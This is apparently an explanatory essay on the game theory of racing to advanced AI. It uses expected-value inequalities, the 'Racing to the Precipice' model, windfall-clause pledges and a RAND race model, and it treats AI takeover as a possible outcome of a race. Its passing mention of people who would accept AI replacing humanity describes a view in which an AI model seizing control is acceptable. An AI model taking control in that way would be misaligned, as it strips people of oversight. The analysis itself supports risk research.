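# Racing to advanced AI when the outcomes are not only victory or doom

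## The two-outcome argument for racing, and what other outcomes do to it

In an AI race, states or companies each try to build advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do, and going faster usually means taking more risk. The goal is called either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Most accounts list the United States and China as the states in the race, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies.

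Some of the people leading the race to advanced AI want to slow it down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said the industry should brake so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about this the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Within two weeks the American and Chinese governments had nonetheless agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and to open a channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

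People disagree about whether the race exists, partly because the word covers several contests. Beall (2025), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, distinguished a familiar competition for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage from an unprecedented one toward superintelligence. In July 2025, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denied that anyone was yet racing to AGI, on the grounds that governments were investing little in cutting-edge systems, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. Sixteen months later, Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, were still asking how real the race was. But the argument below applies to any actor who believes in the race, as many officials do.

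### One argument, two readings

The case for racing is usually that if we do not build advanced AI, our rivals will, and if they build it first, we lose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives two examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early and influential advocate of this view, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good. Hunter Ash was blunter in 2026, writing "They win and you lose." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's limits on China's access to advanced chips partly to the same belief, that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

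Putting the argument in terms of expected value shows what it assumes. The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a 30% chance of paying 1 and a 70% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.3. If the only outcomes are success, worth 1, and failure, worth 0, the expected value of a choice equals its probability of success, so an actor should do whatever makes success most likely.

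An AI race can end in at least three ways. In an own victory, the actor develops advanced AI first and keeps control of it. In a rival victory, the rival does. In an AI takeover, whoever develops it first loses control, and AI systems rather than any human group end up with decisive power. Anyone making a two-outcome argument has to count a rival victory as either a success or a failure, and the resulting advice depends entirely on that choice.

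Suppose a rival's safe victory counts as failure. Let $q$ be the actor's chance of being first and $r$ the takeover risk, the probability that whoever is first loses control. Success then means a safe victory for the actor, which has probability $(1-r)q$, and the actor should race whenever racing raises that probability. This rule can justify accepting a high takeover risk. For example, suppose racing would double the actor's chance of being first, from 0.3 to 0.6, and the takeover risk without racing is 10%. If the actor holds back, its chance of a safe victory is 27%. Racing gives it a better chance as long as the takeover risk stays below 55%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who reason this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

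If a rival's victory also counts as success, then success means that people keep control, no matter which people, and its probability is $1-r$. This probability doesn't depend on the actor's chance of being first. Extra risk taken to be first only makes success less likely, so the actor should never take it. The analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* come close to this reading when they warn that the two countries may drive humanity "off a cliff". So does the AI researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out in a 2023 essay for Time that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move.

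Both readings use the same facts about speed and danger, but they differ on how bad it would be to come second, which people seldom quantify in public debate. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue what its makers intend. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Lawfare quotes both men in an account of the administration's turn against regulation. Their conclusions may or may not be right, but they depend on giving second place a very low value, and Vance uses the word "enslaved" in place of an estimate.

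Some positions fit neither reading. Amodei, who insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, also wants the leading companies to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This looks confused if there are only two possible outcomes, but it can be consistent if there are three. On that view, a rival victory is bad, an AI takeover is worse or more likely than people suppose, and the right speed depends on how much accepting more of one risk reduces the other.

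### A rule with room for more outcomes

Even three outcomes are a simplification. In *Stages of Survival*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists five: nobody ever has AGI; people control it and avoid catastrophe; people control it and cause a catastrophe; AI systems take control without catastrophe; or AI systems take control with catastrophe. He adds that people who argue about the probability of doom often disagree about which of these count as doom. Three values are mostly enough, though, for deciding whether to race. Let $w$ be the value to the actor of its own victory, $l$ the value to it of a rival's victory, and $t$ the value to it of an AI takeover. We fix $w = 1$ as the unit, and $l$ and $t$ can be any numbers, including negative ones.

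If control holds, the actor is first with probability $q$ and second otherwise. If control fails, it gets $t$. So the expected value of a choice is

$$EU = (1-r)\,[\,qw + (1-q)l\,] + rt.$$

Racing changes both probabilities. It raises the chance of being first from $q_H$ (holding back) to $q_R$ (racing), and the takeover risk from $r_H$ to $r_R$. Write $v_H = q_H w + (1-q_H)l$ for what the actor can expect from holding back if control holds, and $v_R$ for the same thing when it races. The difference between the two choices is

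$$EU_R - EU_H = (1-r_R)v_R - (1-r_H)v_H + (r_R - r_H)t.$$

Adding and subtracting $(1-r_R)v_H$ splits this into a gain and a cost. Since $v_R - v_H$ is just $(q_R-q_H)(w-l)$, racing beats holding back when

$$(1-r_R)(q_R-q_H)(w-l) \;>\; (r_R-r_H)(v_H-t).$$

The left side is the gain from speed, which is the extra chance of being first, times the first-mover gap (how much better first place is than second), times the probability of keeping control while racing. The right side is the loss, which is the extra takeover risk times how much worse a takeover is for the actor than the future it could have expected from holding back.

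A better second place weakens the case for racing in two ways. Raising $l$ shrinks the first-mover gap on the left, so there is less to gain by being first. It also raises $v_H$ on the right, because an actor that holds back often comes second, so there is more to lose if control fails. A milder AI takeover strengthens the case for racing, because raising $t$ shrinks the loss on the right and leaves the left side unchanged. This effect is easy to overlook, since hearing that people would keep more after a takeover sounds like a reason to relax.

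In an example with invented numbers, racing raises an actor's chance of being first from 0.3 to 0.6 and the takeover risk from 0.1 to 0.3. The actor's own victory is worth 1 throughout.

| Rival victory ($l$) | AI takeover ($t$) | Expected value of racing | Expected value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.27 | race |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | hold back |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.585 | hold back |
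| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.615 | race |
| 0 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | hold back |

The top two rows are the two readings of the two-outcome argument. In the third, the actor thinks a world led by its rival would be half as good as one it led itself, and the case for racing disappears. In the fourth, it also thinks people would keep something worth 0.3 after an AI takeover, and the case for racing returns. The probabilities are the same in every row. With these probabilities and $t=0$, the case for racing disappears once second place is worth more than about 0.43, and this threshold rises by a little under 0.06 for every 0.1 added to $t$.

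The margins in the third and fourth rows are thin, so small changes in the numbers could reverse the results. If racing raised the takeover risk to 0.25 instead of 0.3, for example, the actor in the third row would race. With other numbers, each value would still push the decision in the same direction, provided that racing raises both the chance of being first and the takeover risk.

The last row matters because many models fix the value of catastrophe at zero. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models two states deciding whether to break an agreement on AI, assigns both sides 0 for any catastrophe and 1 for keeping the agreement. This choice of scale is harmless if a rival victory has a separate value on it. If a rival victory is also worth zero, the model treats losing to the other country as exactly as bad as everyone losing to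 a machine. Roussel and colleagues avoid this by letting the harm from losing control exceed the value of a safe victory. In the example, once a takeover is worse than −0.75, the actor should hold back even though it places no value on coming second.

At the other extreme, a rival victory can be so bad that $v_H$ falls below $t$, making the right side of the inequality negative. If $l$ is −0.5 and $t$ is 0, holding back is worth −0.05 if control holds, which is less than the actor would get from a takeover. Extra takeover risk then counts in favour of racing. An actor with these values would rather see AI systems in charge than its rival, and would destroy the prize to stop its rival from getting it. Few people say this outright, though anyone who takes talk of enslavement literally may be committed to something like it.

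### When the rival is choosing too

The rival is making the same decision, and what each should do may depend on what the other does, which the rule above leaves out. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such situations. Its central idea here is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who like different coffee shops but care most about being together. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, because neither friend would want to leave alone. The concept identifies which combinations are stable but doesn't predict which of them the friends will end up in.

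That is a coordination game, which has more than one equilibrium, and the players' difficulty is settling on the same one. In the version that matters most for AI, the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather have the stag, but each will hunt it only if confident that the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. People who call the AI race inescapable are usually thinking of a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is defection.

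Which game the rivals are playing depends on how they value the outcomes. Suppose two evenly matched rivals each value an AI takeover at zero. If both hold back, each has a 0.5 chance of being first and the takeover risk is 0.1. If both race, their chances are still even, but the risk is 0.3. If only one races, it has a 0.8 chance of being first and the risk is 0.25. These figures are again invented. The table gives the expected value for one of the rivals.

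| | $l=0$ | $l=0.6$ | $l=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.735 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.665 |

When second place is worth nothing, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each side whatever the rival does, so both race and end up with 0.35, when joint restraint would have given them 0.45. When second place is worth 0.6, it is a stag hunt, and each side will hold back if it trusts the other to. At 0.9, each should hold back even against a racing rival, so there is no dilemma. A milder takeover can bring the prisoner's dilemma back. If second place is worth 0.6 and the value of a takeover rises from 0 to 0.3, racing against a cautious rival yields 0.765, compared with 0.75 for joint restraint.

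*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the stag hunt by a different argument. In that post, holding back means not building at all, so if both sides hold back, neither comes second, and the value of losing doesn't affect whether the truce is stable. Stability depends instead on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. Ash had claimed that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. The post replies that the threshold is that high only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. Since the post also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, Ash's figure fits an actor who considers defeat and doom equally bad, as in the first reading of the two-outcome argument.

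"Holding back" can mean racing more slowly or dropping out of the race. The value of second place affects the stability of a truce only if holding back means racing more slowly. Arguments about racing often go wrong by switching between the two meanings.

### Whose values go into the rule

The inequality does not specify whose values $w$, $l$ and $t$ are. Roussel and colleagues use the self-interest of states, by which they mainly mean survival, prosperity and position in the international system. One could instead use the value of each outcome for everyone, counting a person in Lagos or Lyon the same as one in Washington or Beijing, and this can give a very different answer.

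Grace writes that it may not matter much to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a lot. If a company faces the probabilities from the first example, and coming second is worth nothing to its owners, they should race, for an expected value of 0.42 rather than 0.27. If the public is equally happy with either company winning, it should want them to hold back, for an expected value of 0.90 rather than 0.70. The owners and the public agree about the dangers, but they differ in how much they care which company wins.

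The case is less clear between states. Someone who cares about everyone equally may still think that one government would use advanced AI much worse than another, and so see a wide first-mover gap. That view is reasonable, but it needs an argument about how each side would govern. An American official's dislike of coming second is evidence of what second place is worth to that official and, to some extent, to Americans, but it is weak evidence of what second place is worth to the world. The value of a takeover also depends on who is judging it. Mowshowitz mentions people who would accept human extinction if the AI systems that replaced us were valuable in themselves. They would set $t$ much higher than a government looking after its own citizens could accept.

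Individual leaders also have personal interests. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* observed that fast progress might determine whether a particular decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less indefinitely. The author doubted that government leaders think this way but allowed that heads of AI labs might.

### What the rule leaves out

The inequality shows how each value affects the case for racing, but it is simple because it makes some strong assumptions. It uses the same takeover risk whoever comes first, whereas many people who favour racing believe that their own side would be more careful. Grace compares them to someone in a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore, who decides to sprint because another person might sprint less carefully. The inequality also doesn't specify how to convert a share of the world's resources into a value. Entering half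 of them as 0.5 assumes that value rises in proportion to the share. An actor that dislikes gambling with resources, or that would get most of what it wants from half, should enter a higher number.

A bigger problem is that the rule assumes a single choice, while real actors decide repeatedly and watch each other. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an actor who refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, and that racing can turn a feared contest into a real one. A rival who responds by racing too reduces the gain in $q$ and increases $r$. Racing won easily in the first row of the first table. But if the rival's response holds the actor's chance of being first to 0.4 and raises the takeover risk to 0.4, racing is worth 0.24 and holding back is still worth 0.27. This removes the table's strongest case for racing, even if second place is valued no more highly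 than before. The result depends on the rival having been willing to go slow in the first place, and there is little evidence about that.

The rule also leaves out the harm done by delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that opened the campaign for a slowdown, mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI will bring such cures, every year of restraint means deaths that could have been prevented, and these count against holding back. Even a small penalty for delay matters in close cases, and one of 0.03 is enough to reverse the third row of the first table. Amodei still favours slowing down, arguing that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Whether delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how people use the time, and a developer who holds back without using it to make AI safer gains very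 little.

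## "Racing to the Precipice": how much it matters who wins

The claim that competition pushes AI developers into a race to the bottom on safety usually goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Roussel and colleagues credit it with first formalising the idea for superintelligence. A race in which the winner takes everything is only one setting of its model. Two years earlier, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had announced a model in which the danger would depend partly on how strongly each competitor wanted to be the one to develop safe AI first. In the 2013 version this became a parameter called enmity, and the model's results depend heavily on it.

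### The parts of the model

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability $c$, which represents its talent, money and other resources and is drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. Each team also chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level.

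The maximum capability $\mu$ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That seldom lets a weak team catch a strong one when $\mu$ is 10, but when $\mu$ is 0.5, any team can overtake any other by being reckless enough.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$ if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is enmity and runs from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. So the model already has three outcomes. In the notation of the previous section, $w = 1$, $l = 1-e$ and $t = 0$, so enmity is the first-mover gap. The race is winner-take-all only when $e = 1$.

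Enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology gives its owner a large advantage, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb first if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals would be unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet.

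### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below $s - \Delta$. Its expected payoff from doing so is also just under $s-\Delta$, since a win is worth 1 and succeeds with that probability. If it stays behind, it gets $(1-e)s$, which is the value of second place times the chance that the leader's AI is safe. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

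$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing its place, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or total safety if its lead $\Delta$ is at least $e$. When the lead is smaller than $e$, the laggard's equilibrium safety level is exactly $\Delta$ below the leader's. The laggard is then so close behind that the leader would lose its place if it took any more care.

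For example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If second place is worth 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Once second place is worth 0.7 or more, the leader takes every precaution. The leader takes more care because its rival has less reason to overtake it, not because it has become more capable or public-spirited.

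The overall risk is an average over all the leads that could arise. For two teams, with $e$ no larger than $\mu$, it comes to

$$\text{risk} = \frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{e^2}{3\mu^2}.$$

With $\mu = 2$, the risk is 41.7% at full enmity, 22.9% at an enmity of 0.5, and about 5% at an enmity of 0.1. These percentages show how much of the danger in a race can come from the value the teams put on second place. They aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure capability or safety on the model's scale.

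### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. They thought the second case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

In the case with no information, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Each extra win is worth $se$, the chance of success times the first-mover gap. The loss is the extra risk $\varepsilon$ times the team's chance of winning, which is $1/n$ for $n$ teams, because a team's safety level matters only if it wins. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, up to a maximum of 1.

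This is a version of the inequality in the previous section, but here a better second place only shrinks the gain from being first. It no longer gives a team more to lose by racing, because a losing team's carelessness can't spoil the winner's success. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster too, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way, the race became more dangerous because each side bore a smaller share of the consequences of its own choices.

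The paper's formulas give the following disaster risks for $\mu = 2$.

| Teams | Value of second place | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

When all capabilities are known, more teams always means more danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. Five teams that value second place at 0.5 run a slightly higher risk than two that value it at nothing. A government that improved relations between the leading developers while letting the number of teams grow could therefore end up no safer. More teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.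 With $\mu = 4$ and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having many competitors is dangerous, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that firms do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

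The result about information is less secure. Armstrong and colleagues called it surprising that teams could be more dangerous when they knew more about each other, but their formulas contain exceptions. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 67% when they know each other's capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own, because a team that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

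The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so being ahead improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. They found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads were very likely to decide the race, and safer when luck mattered more. They also found that in races decided by small leads, the risk can climb steeply while enmity is still low, so making second place fairly good is not always enough to keep a race safe.

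Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model, but they offer only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and lead, which is too few to test it.

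All these results come from a game in which each team decides once, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes. A team that became alarmed halfway through could not slow down, and teams could not respond to changes in their rivals' behavior. In *AI & Society*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made their paper's practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

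### Improving second place with a pledge

If enmity makes the race dangerous, one remedy is to give the losers a share of the prize. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed something like this, though mainly as a response to unemployment and inequality. An AI firm would commit in advance to donate part of any profits too large to have come from anything but a transformative breakthrough in AI. The rates work like income tax brackets. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

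Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a pledge to the Armstrong model. The winner donates a share $\tau$ of the prize. A second parameter, donation enmity or $e_{wc}$, measures how much the firms mind the prize going to the chosen causes. At 0 they like this as much as winning the money themselves, and at 1 they think it is as bad as a disaster. The values of coming first and second become

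$$w' = (1-\tau) + \tau(1-e_{wc}), \qquad l' = (1-\tau)(1-e) + \tau(1-e_{wc}).$$

The donated part is worth the same to a firm whoever wins, so it drops out of the difference between them. The first-mover gap shrinks from $e$ to $(1-\tau)e$. Winning is also worth a little less than before, and what governs the firms' choices is the size of the gap relative to the value of winning. The effective enmity is therefore

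$$e' = \frac{(1-\tau)\,e}{1-\tau e_{wc}}.$$

In their main example, Bova and colleagues consider two firms that know each other's capabilities during the race, with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 0.5$. The table uses these values and a donation enmity of 0.2. The payoffs are averages for a firm that signs before it knows who is ahead.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Expected payoff per firm |
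|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 21.2% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13.2% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 3.0% | 0.77 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

With a full pledge, neither firm cares who wins, so neither cuts corners. Each gives up the whole prize but is still better off, because the prize is certain to survive. Firms in this example would agree to a full pledge as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.42. With five firms, the limit rises to about 0.67 because the race they are escaping is much worse. Five firms would sign even if they would rather see a competitor keep the money than have it go to the chosen causes.

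The clause that O'Keefe and colleagues drafted is much weaker than this. In their example, a firm with \$5 trillion in profits in 2060 would owe about \$488 billion, or roughly 10%. That is generous by the standards of corporate philanthropy, but according to the table, a pledge of that size barely changes the risk and so would do almost nothing to slow a race.

A full pledge also has to hold once the firms learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw at that point, but their own example suggests otherwise. With a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader gets 0.8 under a full pledge. Without one, it would get its safety level, $\Delta/e$, which is higher than 0.8 whenever its lead is more than 0.4, as it is in 64% of races. In 56% of races, the leader would have taken every precaution anyway, so the clause costs it money without making it any safer. Such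 a leader would accept the pledge before the race and regret it later, so the clause has to be binding.

Binding the winner may be difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about loopholes, creative accounting and outright defiance, and Bova and colleagues add that a firm with transformative AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, differences between English law and that of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, could also make a clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom. In the version that Bova and colleagues analyse, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single firm can block it by refusing.

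Their model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and hand parts of it over. This assumption fits profits better than military dominance. They also leave open how a clause would work across borders or between competitors other than firms. Sharing the prize can still matter even if nobody donates anything, for instance when developers are deciding when to deploy a finished system.

### Disasters that don't fit the scale

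Armstrong and colleagues value a disaster at 0 for everyone and a rival's success between 0 and 1. This scale can't directly represent a disaster that leaves people something, or one that is worse than losing for a team that already values losing at 0. They mention enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to its rival's success, but they leave it aside.

A change of scale fixes part of the problem. A team's choices depend only on the relative distances between its outcomes, so any three values can go into the model as an enmity of

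$$e = \frac{w-l}{w-t}.$$

Suppose second place is worth 0.5. If a disaster is worth 0, enmity is 0.5 and the two-team risk with $\mu = 2$ and all capabilities known is 22.9%, as before. If a disaster would still leave people with something worth 0.3, enmity rises to 0.71 and the risk to 31.5%. If second place is worth nothing and a disaster is worth −1, enmity is 0.5 and the risk is 22.9%, compared with 41.7% when a disaster is worth 0. If second place is still worth nothing but a disaster is worth 0.3, enmity is 1.43, which is outside the range that the 2013 paper covers.

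An enmity of 0.5 can therefore describe a team that could live with its rival's victory or one that would find that victory intolerable but dreads a disaster even more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, all of which bring rivals closer together. Their model equally supports a policy they don't discuss, which is convincing the teams that a disaster would be worse than they think. That could make a race safer even if the rivals trusted each other no more than before.

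Rescaling doesn't help when a disaster would be worse for some teams than for others, because the model gives every team the same enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues let each state value a disaster differently. In their model, as a disaster becomes worse for the states on average, the race becomes safer or stays as it was. The researchers assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, just as democracies tend to be more careful about casualties in war. A democracy then takes fewer safety precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because the autocracy cuts more corners. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe can be worse than defeat, but it is equally bad for both sides.

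## Two states deciding whether to race or pause

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose any level of precaution, from none to total. Governments tend to decide in coarser steps, and in two recent models, each of two states can only race or hold back. In both models, a better outcome for second place makes it easier for the states to hold back together. The models differ on whether it can also end racing.

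### RAND's four numbers

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, model the race with four numbers. The country that builds AGI first gets $A$, and the other gets $B$. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm $c$, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. If only one accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability $x < 1/2$. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first. Exactly one country builds AGI in every case, so holding back means developing at the ordinary pace with more attention to risk.

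Suppose the rival holds back. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to $1-x$, and it also incurs the cost $c$. Since coming first instead of second is worth $A-B$, accelerating pays when

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

Now suppose the rival accelerates. Matching it raises the country's chance of being first from $x$ to 0.5, which is worth as much as before. Matching now has no downside, because both countries already bear $c$. A country should therefore match a racing rival whenever first place is better than second.

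The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the inequality holds and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it fails. The table shows one country's expected payoff when $A=10$, $x=0.3$ and $c=1$.

| | $B=2$ | $B=6$ | $B=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| It accelerates, the rival holds back | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates | 3.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Both accelerate | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

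When second place is worth 2, the extra chance of being first is worth 1.6, which exceeds the loss of 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When second place is worth 6, the extra chance is worth only 0.8, so it is a coordination game. The game changes from one type to the other when second place is worth 5.

Improving the outcome for second place makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Even when second place is worth 9, a country facing a racing rival gets 8.5 by racing and 8.3 by holding back. Mutual racing stays an equilibrium until second place is at least as good as first, which could happen if followers can copy the leader's discoveries for much less than the leader spent on them.

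Restraint is easier to reach when second place is worth more. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is above $(0.5-x)(A-B)/c$. That threshold is 80% when second place is worth 6 and 20% when it is worth 9. Two governments that distrust each other might never be 80% confident of each other's restraint, but 20% confidence requires very little trust.

These figures probably understate how much second place matters, because Abraham and colleagues keep the cost $c$ fixed whatever the other payoffs are. If the cost stands for a chance of losing everything, it should grow when there is more to lose. With second place worth 2, a cost of 1 equals a one-in-six chance of losing an average payoff of 6. Applying the same one-in-six chance when second place is worth 6 lowers the trust a country needs from 80% to 50%.

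### Why racing persists

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the RAND model because a country that holds back alone does nothing to reduce the danger. Both countries incur $c$ in full as soon as one of them accelerates, even if the careful one wins. This assumption makes sense if the danger is that a hurried programme leaks weapons knowledge or provokes a war, but less sense if the danger is that the winner loses control of its AI, since a careful winner should then be safer than a reckless one.

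Now suppose the countries lose $c$ only when an accelerating country comes first. With the numbers above, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when second place is worth less than 6.5 and a coordination game when it is worth between 6.5 and 8.5. Above 8.5, holding back is best whatever the rival does. A good enough second place can therefore end the race, provided that a careful winner is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite assumption further. Its catastrophe harms the leader and follower equally, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

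Racing can also persist against a less threatening rival in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that continuously adjust their speed. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. Safety research advances at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Mutual racing is then an equilibrium unless that risk exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. This threshold doesn't depend on $\beta$, so reducing the harm a firm suffers from its rival's progress can't remove the racing equilibrium.

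Reducing $\beta$ can even make restraint harder. Two firms that start level can keep pace with safety research indefinitely only if the risk is at least $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. With $\alpha=2$ and $g=0.5$, halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises this minimum from 0.5 to 0.75. A lower $\beta$ means the firms do each other less damage by racing, so it takes a greater risk to make them prefer restraint. The model is about firms, though the paper suggests that it might also apply to the United States and China.

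### When the states can respond

Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version played in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability $p$, and the countries collect interim returns from the AI they already have. Let $I_H$ be a country's return per round when both hold back and $I_R$ its return when it accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one speed until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

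$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big] < I_H - I_R.$$

The bracket is the net gain from accelerating in the one-shot game. When $p$ is 0.9, the countries collect interim returns nine times on average before AGI arrives, so small differences in those returns matter a lot. With second place worth 2, joint restraint becomes stable if it earns a country 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. With second place worth 6, restraint stops being stable if accelerating alone earns 0.03 more per round than joint restraint. It seems more realistic that accelerating alone earns more, since developers with better models attract more customers. Ordinary commercial rewards can therefore make restraint unstable even when second place is good and neither country is desperate to reach AGI first.

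The prospects improve if countries can respond to each other. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Leaving interim returns aside, this makes restraint stable when

$$c > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B).$$

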